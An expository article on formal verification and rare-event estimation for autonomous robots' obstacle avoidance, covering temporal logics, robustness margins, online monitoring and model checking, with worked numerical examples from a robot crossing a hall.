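# Verifying that autonomous agents always avoid obstacles, and estimating how robustly they do so when failures are rare

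## Agents, modes and the requirement to avoid obstacles

An autonomous agent is a machine or program that decides for itself what to do next. Driverless cars, delivery drones and warehouse robots are examples, and nearly all such agents must avoid obstacles. Two disciplines offer ways to check that they do. Formal verification, a branch of computer science, tries to prove from a mathematical model that a system meets its requirement in every case the model allows. Rare-event estimation, a branch of statistics, estimates how often a system fails when failures are so rare that an ordinary series of tests may contain none.

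Either way, someone has to state the requirement exactly, and everyday language is rarely exact enough. Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues (2023), in *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour*, cite a German traffic rule under which a driver who moves left to overtake must not endanger anyone following. A driving examiner can judge during the test what counts as endangering, but the researchers who formalised the rule for autonomous vehicles had to define it precisely in advance.

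### Runs, states and modes

The *state* of an agent and its surroundings is everything at one moment that affects what happens next. For a wheeled robot, that means its position, heading and speed, and the positions of the people around it. A *run* is one complete execution of the agent in its environment, and the sequence of states recorded during a run is a *trajectory*. Pnueli (1977), in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, described a system by its states, its starting state and a relation that lists which states can follow which. Several states may follow the same one, so a system can have many possible runs. Pnueli was mainly interested in computer programs, but said the description also fits programs that drive robots, provided that they evolve in discrete steps.

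A physical robot moves continuously, while its software and equipment switch between distinct operating conditions, called *modes*. The mode determines how the continuous state evolves. A system with both continuous states and discrete modes is a *hybrid system*. In a heated room, for example, the temperature T changes at the rate 15 − T while the radiator is off, drifting towards 15 degrees, and at the rate 25 − T while it is on, drifting towards 25. The thermostat switches between the two modes. *The Theory of Hybrid Automata* represents such a system as a graph, with a node for each mode and an arrow for each possible switch. Each node specifies how the variables may start, what must stay true of them in that mode, and how they change.

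Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2019) observe in *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* that autonomous robots are hybrid by nature because they combine hardware with software. The full state therefore consists of the continuous state and the current mode. Two robots can pass the same spot at the same speed but have different chances of avoiding obstacles if only one has a good position fix.

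### Where chance comes in

Sensor noise, other people's movements and equipment faults make one run differ from the next. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) groups these influences into a single variable, the disturbance x. It might include the error in every range reading, the path of every passer-by and the time at which a sensor fails. For a given x, the agent and its environment always produce the same trajectory, s = f(x). A probability density p(x) describes how likely each disturbance is, so each run can be treated as a random draw.

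Some parts of x have better-known probabilities than others. An engineer can measure the noise of a laser scanner on a bench, but nobody can accurately predict the paths of pedestrians and other vehicles. For that reason, Gao, Abate and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal Logic Trees for Model Checking and Control Synthesis*, doubt that a designer can write down every possibility in advance. Industry distinguishes faults from poor decisions, though either can make a robot hit a shelf. As Sogokon and colleagues explain, *functional safety* concerns hardware and software failures, while *nominal safety* concerns the agent's decisions when everything works.

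In a hybrid system, chance can affect the modes as well. The general model in *Uncertainty propagation of stochastic hybrid systems* (2024) has noise in the motion within each mode, switches at random moments, and a random state immediately after a switch. It also has forced switches, which happen whenever the state enters a particular region. A model need not include all of these features. *Dynamic Logics of Dynamical Systems* (2012) describes some models with chance only in the discrete switching, and others with chance in the continuous motion too. A model with noisy motion but no way for localisation to fail assigns that failure a probability of zero. Richer models are harder to analyse, because the mix of discrete parts, continuous parts and uncertainty makes exact solutions hard or impossible to obtain (*Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems*, 2021).

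### Always, eventually and until

Temporal logic is a notation for requirements on how things unfold over time. The version that most later work builds on is *linear temporal logic* (LTL), which treats a run as a sequence of discrete steps. Its building blocks are plain statements that are true or false at each step, such as "the robot is in the unsafe region". The familiar connectives combine them: ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", ⇒ for "implies". Temporal operators then tie the statements to time. Besides a "next" operator for the following step, these are the main ones:

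| Formula | Read as | True when |
|---|---|---|
| □ φ | always φ | φ holds now and at every later step |
| ◇ φ | eventually φ | φ holds now or at some later step |
| φ U ψ | φ until ψ | ψ holds at some step, and φ holds at every step before it |

The avoidance requirement in LTL is short:

□ ¬unsafe

Nesting the operators gives more elaborate requirements, and the order matters. □◇ office means that the robot visits the office infinitely often, while ◇□ office means that it eventually reaches the office and stays there forever. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that must keep returning to two offices, must visit the break room at least once, and must never enter the conference room while it is busy. The last requirement is written □ (busy ⇒ ¬conference). *Context-Triggered Robust MPC for Temporal Logic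 Specifications* (Bahari Kordabad, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that moves between two rooms with a sliding door. It must always avoid the walls, and whenever the request for a particular target persists, it must eventually reach that target and remain there.

In LTL, a step has no duration, and "unsafe" is simply true or false. *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals* (Maler and Nickovic, 2004) introduced a logic for signals that vary continuously, now known as *signal temporal logic* (STL). Each of its basic statements is an inequality in which some function of the state, such as a distance, is at least a given threshold. Its operators carry time intervals. At time t, □[a,b] φ means that φ holds at every moment from t + a to t + b, and ◇[a,b] φ means that φ holds at some moment in that span. The formula φ U[a,b] ψ means that ψ holds at some moment in the span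 and that φ holds from t until then.

Sogokon and colleagues write the avoidance requirement for a vehicle and an obstacle as

□[0,∞) dist(vehicle, obstacle) ≥ d_min

where d_min is the smallest acceptable distance. The unsafe region can have a less simple shape. For two aircraft, Corso and colleagues give a formula under which horizontal separation below 500 feet and vertical separation below 100 feet must never occur together. Either alone is acceptable.

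The move from discrete steps to continuous time matters in practice because readings taken at discrete steps can miss a violation. Suppose a robot moves at 1 metre per second and logs its distance to a pillar every half second. Between two readings of 0.5 metres, it can move to 0.25 metres from the pillar and back again, so the log satisfies the requirement even though the robot's motion violates it.

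### Safety properties and the robot that never moves

Obstacle avoidance is a *safety property*, so a finite recording is enough to prove that a run has violated it. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) defines a safety property as a requirement where every run that violates it contains a point after which no continuation can satisfy it. Suppose the robot must stay at least half a metre from a pillar and comes within 0.4 metres of it after 12 seconds. The first 12 seconds of the trajectory prove the violation, whatever the robot does next.

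The opposite case is a *liveness property*, in which every finite beginning has some continuation that satisfies it. For example, "the robot eventually reaches the far door" sets no deadline. A robot that has not arrived after an hour might still do so, which means no finite recording can refute the requirement. This difference matters a lot for testing. Corso and colleagues note that a concrete counterexample is enough to refute a safety property, while showing that a liveness property is violated takes a formal argument. The technical sense of "safety" is also narrower than the industrial one. Sogokon and colleagues warn that engineers count deadlines, stability and eventually reaching a target among their safety-critical requirements.

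A requirement that only prohibits things has an obvious loophole. If every obstacle is fixed and the robot starts far enough from all of them, it can satisfy the avoidance formula by never moving. (In a hall full of people even this may fail, since someone can walk up to it. The formula refers only to distance, and it makes no difference who closed the gap.) The remedy is to add a goal. A *reach-avoid* formula joins the two demands:

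◇[0,T] target ∧ □[0,T] safe

The robot must reach the target within T time units and stay in the safe set for all T units. A motionless robot now fails unless it starts at the target. The formula safe U[0,T] target is slightly weaker because it requires the robot to stay safe only until it reaches the target. A robot that reaches the target and then reverses into a pillar within the T time units satisfies this "until" formula but violates the first requirement.

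Alpern and Schneider showed that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, and they use "until" without a deadline as an example. The timed reach-avoid formula has a deadline T, and a run that has not reached the goal by then can no longer satisfy it. By their definition, the whole formula is therefore a safety property, even though it requires the robot to reach a goal. A recording of length T is enough to determine whether a run satisfies the formula.

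### A robot crossing a hall

Consider a robot with 60 seconds to cross a hall. Let d(t) be the true distance in metres, at time t, between the robot's body and the nearest obstacle. The avoidance requirement is

□[0,60] (d(t) ≥ 0.5)

The robot estimates its own position, a task known as localisation, by matching laser scans to a stored map. In the *normal* mode the match is good and the estimate is accurate. In the *degraded* mode the match has failed, so the robot counts wheel turns instead, and the error grows as it drives. Its planner aims for half a metre of clearance in both modes, but it can only use the estimated position. The requirement has to refer to the true distance d(t) because, in the degraded mode, the estimated clearance can be ample while d(t) is well below 0.5.

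The figures are invented, and the model is as simple as possible. Each run starts in one mode and keeps it to the end. Localisation is degraded at the start with probability 1 in 10,000. A degraded run violates the requirement with probability 0.2, and a normal run with probability 1 in a million. The *violation probability*, the probability that a random run breaks the requirement, is the sum over the two modes:

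0.0001 × 0.2 + 0.9999 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.000021

That is about 2.1 in 100,000, or one run in roughly 48,000, and nearly all of it comes from the degraded mode. The figure is meaningful only as a probability per 60-second crossing. Aviation authorities likewise express fatality rates per 100,000 flight hours. If the robot crossed the hall without pause, 60 times an hour, and each crossing were an independent draw from the model, it would violate the requirement about once in 800 hours.

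### Three questions about the same robot

An analyst can ask three questions about the requirement: whether any run that the model allows can violate it, how likely a violation is, and by how much a run meets it. These questions call for different evidence, and an answer to one may reveal little about the others.

Whether any run can violate the requirement depends on which disturbances the model allows, not on how likely they are. The robot in the hall can violate it, since violations have a positive probability in both modes. If sensor errors follow a bell curve, an error of any size is possible, so some allowed run will usually end up too close to an obstacle. Modellers therefore tend to put limits on the disturbances when they want to show that no run violates the requirement. Bahari Kordabad and colleagues do this for their robot with the sliding door, and require that it satisfy its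 formula with probability one. This is slightly weaker than requiring every run to satisfy the formula, because some runs may still violate it as long as their total probability is zero.

The formula determines only whether an individual run satisfies the requirement. Calculating the probability of a violation also requires the density p(x), because that probability depends on how likely different runs are. Corso and colleagues write it as the average, over disturbances drawn from p(x), of a quantity that equals 1 when f(x) violates the requirement and 0 when it does not. They treat the search for a single violating run as a separate task. This separation makes sense because one such run would prove that the robot in the hall can fail, but would not show whether it fails once in 48,000 crossings or once in two.

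The violation probability also doesn't measure how closely the robot passes obstacles. A crossing whose closest approach to an obstacle is 0.52 metres counts as a success, and so does one whose closest approach is 2 metres. STL can also assign each run a signed number, the *robustness margin*, which here would be 0.02 for the first crossing and 1.5 for the second. A robot that always passes pillars at 0.52 metres has a violation probability of zero, but it has only 2 centimetres to spare if the floor is more slippery than the model assumed.

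## The robustness margin of a single run

A formula has to produce a number instead of a truth value to distinguish a run with 2 centimetres to spare from one with 2 metres. Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, illustrated this with two signals. Both satisfy the requirement that whenever the value drops below −10, it must rise above 10 within 2 time units, but one does so by such a small margin that a little noise is enough to make it fail. They worked in metric temporal logic, a close relative of STL in which the basic statements are about whether the state lies in some set. Donzé and Maler followed in 2010 with a margin for real-valued signals, and *Temporal Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications* (2022) also credits them with the first attempt to measure robustness in time. The definitions below follow *Efficient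 Robust Monitoring for STL* (Donzé, Ferrère and Maler, 2013). Researchers have since proposed many other scores, but Koll, Rosulek and Abbas (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic*, describe this one as still the most common in testing and monitoring.

### From formula to number

The margin of a formula is defined recursively from the margins of its parts, starting with *predicates*, which are STL's basic inequalities. We write ρ(φ, t) for the margin of φ at time t, and ∨ for "or".

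| Formula | Margin at time t |
|---|---|
| f(x) ≥ c | f(x(t)) − c |
| ¬φ | −ρ(φ, t) |
| φ ∧ ψ | the smaller of ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t) |
| φ ∨ ψ | the larger of ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t) |
| □[a,b] φ | the smallest ρ(φ, t′) for t′ from t + a to t + b |
| ◇[a,b] φ | the largest ρ(φ, t′) for t′ from t + a to t + b |
| φ U[a,b] ψ | the largest value, for t′ from t + a to t + b, of min(ρ(ψ, t′), smallest ρ(φ, t″) for t″ from t to t′) |

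"Always" and "and" both take a minimum, because "always" is equivalent to joining the conditions at every moment with "and". In continuous time, a signal may approach its smallest value without reaching it, so the exact definitions use the infimum and supremum instead of the minimum and maximum. The margin of a run is the margin of the whole formula at time 0.

Suppose the robot in the hall passes a pillar, and five readings of the true distance represent the whole crossing: 3.0, 1.4, 0.8, 1.1 and 2.0 metres. Subtracting the 0.5-metre limit gives 2.5, 0.9, 0.3, 0.6 and 1.5. The smallest is 0.3, so the run has a margin of 0.3 metres.

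Now add a parked trolley. The robot must stay at least 0.5 metres from both obstacles, so at each reading the smaller margin counts.

| Reading | Pillar distance (m) | Pillar margin | Trolley distance (m) | Trolley margin | Smaller margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
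| 5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The run now scores 0.2 because of the trolley at the fourth reading. Scoring each obstacle over the whole run first and then taking the smaller of 0.3 and 0.2 gives the same result.

The margin for "safe until target" takes one more step to calculate. Suppose the target is the area within 1 metre of the far door, and the robot's distances from the door are 8, 6, 4, 2 and 0.4 metres. The target margins are then −7, −5, −3, −1 and 0.6. Each reading is a possible moment of arrival, and its score is the smaller of its target margin and the worst safety margin so far. The first four readings score −7, −5, −3 and −1. The fifth scores 0.2, the smaller of 0.6 and 0.2. The run's margin is the highest of these scores, 0.2.

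### What the sign and the size guarantee

Donzé and colleagues state two theorems about the margin. The first, *soundness*, is that a run with a positive margin satisfies the formula and a run with a negative margin violates it. A run with a margin of zero may do either. For example, a robot whose closest approach is exactly 0.5 metres satisfies "always d ≥ 0.5" and violates "always d > 0.5", but its margin is zero for both because the margin doesn't depend on whether the boundary itself is allowed.

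The second theorem concerns the size of the margin. If a run satisfies the formula with margin ρ, every other run whose signals differ from it by less than ρ at every moment also satisfies the formula. Fainekos and Pappas picture this as a tube around the trajectory, and prove the corresponding result for runs that violate the formula. The guarantee covers only the recorded run and runs close to it, and does not show how the margin varies over many runs.

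The theorem of Donzé and colleagues allows for differences in the signals that the predicates compare with thresholds, which here are distances from obstacles. A guarantee about the robot's position also requires a limit on how fast each predicate function changes as the robot moves. A function with such a limit is called *Lipschitz*. Distance from a fixed pillar is Lipschitz with constant 1, because a robot that moves 10 centimetres can get at most 10 centimetres closer. If the constant is L, the guaranteed displacement is the margin divided by L. *Temporal Logic Resilience for Continuous-time Systems* (2026) shows that the margin of the whole formula is Lipschitz whenever all the predicate functions are, since taking minima and maxima does not amplify differences.

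A badly chosen predicate can give a margin with the right sign but a misleading size. If the limit is 0.5 metres, a programmer might compare the squared distance with 0.25 to avoid computing a square root. At 0.8 metres the margin is then 0.64 − 0.25 = 0.39 square metres, although a displacement of 0.3 metres is enough to reach the limit. When an obstacle moves, the margin must allow for errors in both its position and the robot's. If the robot and a passer-by could each be 0.2 metres from their logged positions, the gap between them could be 0.4 metres smaller than recorded, so a margin of 0.3 metres would not rule out a violation.

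Fainekos and Pappas avoid the problem of scale by defining the margin of a predicate as the distance to the boundary of its set, with a minus sign outside the set. The margin computed for a whole formula can still understate the true tolerance. Suppose a robot stands at position 0 in a corridor and must always be in zone A, from −1 to 2 metres, or in zone B, from −2 to 1. Together the zones cover everything between −2 and 2, so the robot has 2 metres of room on either side. But it is only 1 metre from the nearest edge of each zone, and the margin of an "or" is the larger of the two margins, so the computed margin is 1 metre. Fainekos and Pappas prove that this understatement cannot happen for a satisfied formula built only from "and" and "always", with negation applied only to basic statements. Avoiding fixed obstacles can be written in that form, so with their predicates its margin is exactly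 the displacement that the run can tolerate.

The second theorem also applies to a log of *estimated* positions. If the estimates give a margin of 0.3 metres, the robot's true trajectory meets the requirement as long as every estimate was off by less than 0.3 metres. The estimates can be that accurate in the normal mode, but in the degraded mode the position error grows and can exceed 0.3 metres while the computed margin stays the same.

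### What the minimum leaves out

A run's margin depends only on its worst moment. Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta (2019), in *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic*, distinguish *locality*, where the signal at a single time point determines the score, from *masking*, where the other parts of the formula have no effect on it.

Because of locality, the margin does not reflect how long the danger lasts or how often it recurs. The robot that passes the pillar once at 0.8 metres scores 0.3, as does one that stays 0.8 metres from an obstacle for the full minute and one that swerves to 0.8 metres ten times. An operator who worries about a sudden push from a passer-by would not rank these three runs equally. Among runs that violate the requirement, a 5-centimetre intrusion that lasts a tenth of a second scores the same as one that lasts half a minute.

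Masking is most troublesome when a formula mixes units. If the pillar requirement also includes a speed limit of 2 metres per second and the robot's top speed is 1.9, the speed margin is 0.1. The distance margin is 0.3, so the run scores 0.1 and the distance has no influence. In kilometres per hour, the same speed margin is 0.36, so the run scores 0.3 and the speed has no influence. Changing units never changes a margin's sign, but comparing the sizes of such mixed margins means little until someone decides how many metres of clearance are worth one metre per second.

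A conditional requirement can have a positive margin in a run that never tests it. Let q be the quality of the laser match, from 0 to 1, and suppose the robot must slow to 0.1 metres per second within 2 seconds whenever q falls below 0.6. In logic, "if A then B" means "not A, or B", so its margin is the larger of the margins for "not A" and for B. In a run where q never drops below 0.9, the margin is therefore at least 0.3, even if the brakes are broken. *RTAMT* (Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković, 2025) describes a software library for monitoring STL formulas that can detect this. The user labels each variable as an input or an output, and the library can compute a margin for the outputs alone. With q as the input, that margin is infinite for this run, which shows that the requirement held only because its condition never arose.

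The usual margin of a predicate also ignores the direction of travel. A robot 0.8 metres from a pillar scores 0.3 whether it is approaching or leaving. Lin, Li and Althoff (2023), in *Model Predictive Robustness of Signal Temporal Logic Predicates*, instead simulate possible futures of the vehicle. They estimate the probability that the predicate keeps its present truth value at each step, average these probabilities and rescale the result to lie between −1 and 1. Because the simulations are slow, they train a statistical model to predict the score. A trajectory planner that used this score obeyed traffic rules more robustly than the human drivers in a recorded dataset. However, the score depends on the prediction model and is not a length, so it does not guarantee that the run could tolerate a displacement of a given size.

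### Averages and time shifts

Averaging the margins over the run makes duration count, but a plain average can be positive even when the robot violates the specification. If the robot's third margin were −0.1 instead of 0.3, the five margins would still average 1.08. *Robust Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications using Average Space Robustness* (2016) develops an averaged score for discrete-time signals. According to Mehdipour and colleagues, a positive value of this score does not guarantee that the run satisfies the specification, so a controller that uses it needs extra constraints.

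Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta (2019), in *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, found a way to average and keep the sign. They rescale every signal to lie between −1 and 1, and score a predicate s ≥ c as (s − c)/2. For an "always" formula with N readings whose scores η₁, …, η_N are all positive, the overall score is

η = [(1 + η₁)(1 + η₂) … (1 + η_N)]^(1/N) − 1

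If any reading scores zero or less, the positive scores count as zero and the overall score is the ordinary average. One violation therefore keeps the overall score from being positive, and a longer violation lowers it further.

If the largest distance is taken to be 5 metres, the pillar run's readings score 0.25, 0.09, 0.03, 0.06 and 0.15, and the overall score is about 0.11. A robot that stays at 0.8 metres throughout scores 0.03, so the new measure separates two runs that have the same minimum. It also ranks some runs in a worrying order. A robot that spends four readings at 4.5 metres and one at 0.51 scores about 0.31, ten times as much as the robot that stays at 0.8, even though being 2 centimetres closer at the 0.51 reading would violate the requirement. Mehdipour and colleagues argue that their score gives a better margin against disturbances. That may be true over a whole run, but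 the score no longer guarantees a margin at the worst moment. Rescaling makes different units comparable, but someone still has to choose the scale.

Other researchers keep the minimum and smooth it, because an optimiser that searches for low-margin runs works better on a function without sharp corners. A common formula replaces the minimum of a₁, …, a_m by

−(1/β) ln(e^(−βa₁) + … + e^(−βa_m))

where a larger β gives a closer approximation. For the five pillar margins, β = 10 gives 0.295, close to the true 0.3. With β = 1 the result is −0.69, a negative score for a safe run. The corresponding formula for the maximum errs upwards, so a smoothed "eventually" can be positive when the robot never reaches its target. The sign is reliable only when the score is further from zero than the largest possible error.

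A margin can also be measured in time. In *Time-Robust Control for STL Specifications*, Rodionova, Lindemann and colleagues (2021) count how long each predicate keeps its truth value, forwards or backwards from a given moment, and make the count negative if the predicate is false. They then combine the counts with the same minima and maxima as before. Suppose the robot must reach the door within 60 seconds, and it arrives after 52 and stays. Counting backwards from the deadline gives 8 seconds at the door, so the robot could have arrived 8 seconds later and still met the deadline. For avoidance, the forward count measures the length of an intrusion. If the robot is too close for eight consecutive readings, its time margin at the first is −7 steps, because seven more unsafe readings follow.

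This measure captures duration, which the ordinary margin does not, but it ignores depth. The robot could have been 1 millimetre or 40 centimetres too close. A score of zero is again ambiguous, and this happens more often because an intrusion lasting a single reading scores zero. The measure also jumps as the trajectory changes, which rules out the usual gradient methods. Rodionova and colleagues instead use mixed-integer programming, a slower kind of optimisation that handles yes-or-no variables directly.

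### Between two readings

The robot's speed limits how far its distance to an obstacle can fall below the logged readings. For example, a robot might drive at up to 2 metres per second among fixed obstacles and log its distance to the nearest one every 0.1 seconds. Any moment between two readings is within 0.05 seconds of one of them, and in that time the robot moves at most 0.1 metres. Its true minimum distance is therefore at most 0.1 metres below the smallest reading.

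Comparing neighbouring readings gives a sharper bound. Suppose two readings a and b are Δ seconds apart, the top speed is v and the distance falls to m in between. The robot needs at least (a − m)/v seconds to get down to m and (b − m)/v to get back up to b. Both have to fit into Δ, so

m ≥ (a + b − vΔ)/2

The loss is largest when the two readings are equal. For the earlier robot that twice logged 0.5 metres from a pillar, the formula gives the same minimum of 0.25 metres. At 2 metres per second with ten readings a second, a smallest reading of 0.8 metres proves a true margin of at least 0.2 metres, while a smallest reading of 0.55 metres is inconclusive. If the sensor is accurate, a reading below 0.5 metres proves a violation without any allowance for the loss. If people can walk towards the robot at 1.5 metres per second, the gap can close at 3.5 metres per second, and the possible loss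 rises to 0.175 metres.

In *Robust Sampling for MITL Specifications*, Fainekos and Pappas used this kind of reasoning to test continuous-time requirements on discrete data. Their 2009 paper shows that if the state can move at most E(Δ) in one sampling step, the sampled and continuous margins differ by at most E(Δ), for any formula built from the operators in the table above. In the hall, this bound is 0.2 metres, twice the allowance needed for avoidance alone, because the general theorem covers moments up to a full step from a reading. The theorem also requires a constant sampling step that divides the formula's time limits evenly.

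When readings are sparse, a monitor that checks only the readings can accept a requirement that none of them tests. With a reading every half second, none falls between 2.1 and 2.4 seconds, so the monitor accepts "always safe from 2.1 to 2.4 seconds" regardless of where the robot was. Fainekos and Pappas exclude such cases with conditions on the sampling step and the length of the recording.

Continuous-time monitors do not remove the error on their own. The monitor by Donzé and colleagues draws straight lines between data points, so the distance it interpolates never falls below the smaller of the two recorded distances. Interpolating the robot's *position* and then computing the distance works better because it can detect that the robot cut a corner through an obstacle, but it assumes that the robot drove straight between recorded points.

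### Monitoring while the robot moves

Once a run is over, a program can compute its margin by working backwards from the last reading. Koll and colleagues describe a standard method that does this by filling in a table with a row for each reading and a column for each part of the formula. A monitor on a moving robot has to work forwards instead, as readings arrive. Koll and colleagues also adapt the table method for a tester and a manufacturer who do not trust each other, so that both learn the margin while the formula and the trajectory stay secret.

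For a single 60-second crossing that is easy, because the monitor needs only the smallest margin so far. A robot that drives all day is harder. Its operator may want to know, at every moment, the smallest margin over the last 60 seconds. At ten readings a second, a naive program would go through 600 numbers for every new one. Donzé and colleagues use an algorithm by Daniel Lemire that keeps a short list of candidates instead. For a minimum, it works like this:

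1. When a new margin arrives, delete candidates from the end of the list for as long as they are at least as large as the new one. They are older and no smaller, so they can never be the minimum again.
2. Add the new margin to the end of the list.
3. Delete the first candidate if it is now too old for the window.
4. The first candidate is the minimum.

With a window of three readings, the pillar margins 2.5, 0.9 and 0.3 leave only 0.3 on the list. After 0.6 and 1.5 arrive, the list is 0.3, 0.6, 1.5 and the minimum is still 0.3. If the next margin is 1.2, it displaces 1.5, and 0.3 drops out because it is no longer in the window. The list is then 0.6, 1.2, and the minimum is 0.6. Each margin joins the list once and leaves it at most once, so the total work grows in proportion to the number of readings, whatever the length of the window. The same paper rewrites a time-limited "until" using "eventually",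 "always" and an "until" without time limits, each of which also takes work proportional to the number of readings.

Formulas about the future pose another difficulty because their current value depends on readings that do not exist yet. The RTAMT library, which works with the Robot Operating System and the simulation software Simulink, handles this by delaying its output. It calculates how far ahead a formula reaches, which is 60 seconds for □[0,60] and 65 for □[0,60] ◇[0,5], and reports the margin after that delay. It does this by translating the formula into one about the past, so that "always in the next 60 seconds" becomes "always in the last 60 seconds", evaluated a minute later. *On-Line Monitoring for Temporal Logic Robustness* (2014) also allows operators about the past, but measures its intervals in readings instead of seconds, so 600 readings span a minute only while the sensor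 keeps to ten readings a second.

A one-minute delay is acceptable in a report but makes the margin useless as an alarm. However, the readings from part of a run already limit what the final margin can be. The smallest margin so far is an upper limit, because later readings can only lower it. Distance cannot be negative, so the final margin also cannot be below −0.5. After three readings of the pillar run, it must therefore lie between −0.5 and 0.3. If the fourth reading were 0.4 metres, the upper limit would drop to −0.1, so a violation would be certain and a simulation could stop there. This running minimum also serves as a score in multilevel splitting, which copies the runs closest to failure.

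Satisfaction usually takes longer to establish. Half a second before the end, a robot that is 2 metres from the nearest fixed obstacle and limited to 2 metres per second can get no closer than 1 metre, so its final margin is certain to be 0.3. Without a speed limit, the monitor would have to wait for the end of the run. For "eventually", the largest margin so far is a lower limit on the final margin, so a single positive value establishes satisfaction. A reach-avoid formula combines "always" and "eventually". An early collision can refute it, but early arrival cannot confirm it because the robot must stay safe until the time is up.

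Ahmad (2026), in *Quantitative temporal logic for safe and robust planning, learning, and control*, extends this computation of an interval for a partial run to scores that use arithmetic and geometric means. A violation of the avoidance requirement immediately fixes the sign of such a score, but its size keeps changing until the run ends because every later reading enters the average.

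## Proving avoidance from a model

A robustness margin covers one run and the runs close to it. To show that no run can reach the unsafe region, an analyst needs a model of the agent and its surroundings. The analyst can search a finite list of states, compute sets that contain every state the agent could reach, or find a function whose values show that the agent can't reach the unsafe region. All three also have versions for models in which a violation is possible but unlikely.

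### Searching a finite model

If a model has finitely many states, a program can check avoidance by search. It starts with the set of initial states and keeps adding every state that can follow one already in the set, until there are no new states to add. The formula □ ¬unsafe holds exactly when the final set contains no unsafe state. The program can also search backwards, starting with the unsafe states and repeatedly adding every state that has at least one successor in the set. If the final set contains no initial state, no run can reach an unsafe state.

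Gao and colleagues give the example of a traffic light with five states: red, red and yellow together, green, yellow, and black, which means the light has stopped working. Each coloured state has one arrow to the next coloured state and another to black, because the light can fail at any time. After a repair, the light returns to red. If the requirement is that the light never goes black, a search from red finds a violation in the first round. The model contains no probabilities, so a fault that happens once in ten years counts as much as the change from yellow to red.

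For more elaborate LTL formulas, the program first translates the formula's negation into an automaton, a machine that accepts exactly the runs that violate the formula. It then checks whether the model has any run that the automaton accepts.

### Computing a tiny probability without sampling

When the arrows carry probabilities, a similar backward calculation gives the violation probability. Let V_k(s) be the probability that a system in state s reaches an unsafe state within k steps. It is 1 if s is unsafe. If s is safe, V₀(s) is 0, and for larger k

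V_k(s) = the sum over all next states s′ of P(s, s′) × V_(k−1)(s′)

where P(s, s′) is the probability of moving from s to s′ in one step.

For the robot in the hall, let each step last one second. In the earlier model, a run stayed in the mode it started in. Now suppose localisation can also fail during the crossing and, once it fails, never recovers.

| From | To normal | To degraded | To unsafe |
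|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | the remainder | 0.000001 | 0.000000017 |
| Degraded | 0 | 0.9963 | 0.0037 |

Over 60 steps, the last column reproduces the earlier violation probabilities of about 1 in a million for a run that stays in the normal mode and 0.2 for a degraded one. The recursion fills in a table from the top:

| Steps left | V from normal | V from degraded |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.000000017 | 0.0037 |
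| 2 | 0.000000038 | 0.0074 |
| 3 | 0.000000062 | 0.0111 |
| 60 | 0.0000071 | 0.199 |

With two steps left, for example, a robot in the normal mode can violate the requirement immediately (probability 0.000000017), lose localisation and then violate it (0.000001 × 0.0037), or stay in the normal mode and violate it in the last step (about 0.000000017). Since one run in 10,000 starts in the degraded mode, the overall violation probability is 0.0001 × 0.199 + 0.9999 × 0.0000071, or about 2.7 in 100,000, compared with 2.1 in 100,000 without failures during the crossing.

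A simulation of 10,000 such crossings would usually contain no violations. The recursion takes only 60 rounds of a few multiplications, and would take the same number if the probabilities were a million times smaller. It also tracks the degraded mode in a separate column, however rarely a run enters that mode.

The same method handles reach-avoid requirements. *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems* (Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2026) sets the value to 1 on the target and 0 on the unsafe set, and gives every other state the value 0 when no steps remain.

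### From a continuous state to a grid

A robot's position is continuous, so a finite model has to group positions into cells. The model includes an arrow from cell A to cell B whenever the robot can move from *some* position in A into B. Every real run then corresponds to a path through the cells, so a proof that every path avoids the obstacles also holds for the robot.

The finite model can contain a path into an obstacle that the real robot cannot follow. Suppose the cells are 1 metre wide and the robot moves at most 0.1 metres per step. A robot at the edge of a cell can cross into the next one, so the model has an arrow between them, and it contains a path through ten cells in ten steps. A real robot would cover at most 1 metre in that time. If such a path ends in an obstacle, the analyst has to divide the cells more finely and try again. When the model includes probabilities, the states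 within a cell may have different chances of moving to the next, so each arrow gets a range of probabilities. Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian note that these ranges are especially hard to compute for nonlinear motion.

The main difficulty is the number of cells. With 100 values each for two position coordinates, heading and speed, the grid has 100 million cells. A second localisation mode doubles that. One passer-by with a position and a velocity adds four more variables, which multiplies the number of cells by another 100 million.

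Gao and colleagues avoid the grid by building a tree of sets directly from an LTL formula. One version of the tree gives a smaller set, in which every state satisfies the requirement, and another gives a larger set, outside which no state does. If all the robot's possible starting states lie in the smaller set, the requirement is proved. If any lies outside the larger set, the requirement fails. Otherwise, the method can't determine whether the requirement holds.

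### Following every run at once

*Reachability analysis* also works with sets of continuous states, but follows them forwards in time. It goes like this:

1. Start with a set that contains every possible initial state.
2. Compute a set that contains every state the agent can occupy during the next short interval, under all the disturbances the model allows.
3. Check whether this set overlaps an obstacle. If it does not, take the states at the end of the interval and go back to step 2 until time runs out.

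If no set overlaps an obstacle, every run avoids the obstacles. Each set covers a whole time interval, so this also rules out collisions between readings. An overlap is inconclusive because the computed set usually includes states that no run reaches. The analyst can then use shorter intervals or a more flexible shape, or split the initial set and follow each piece separately.

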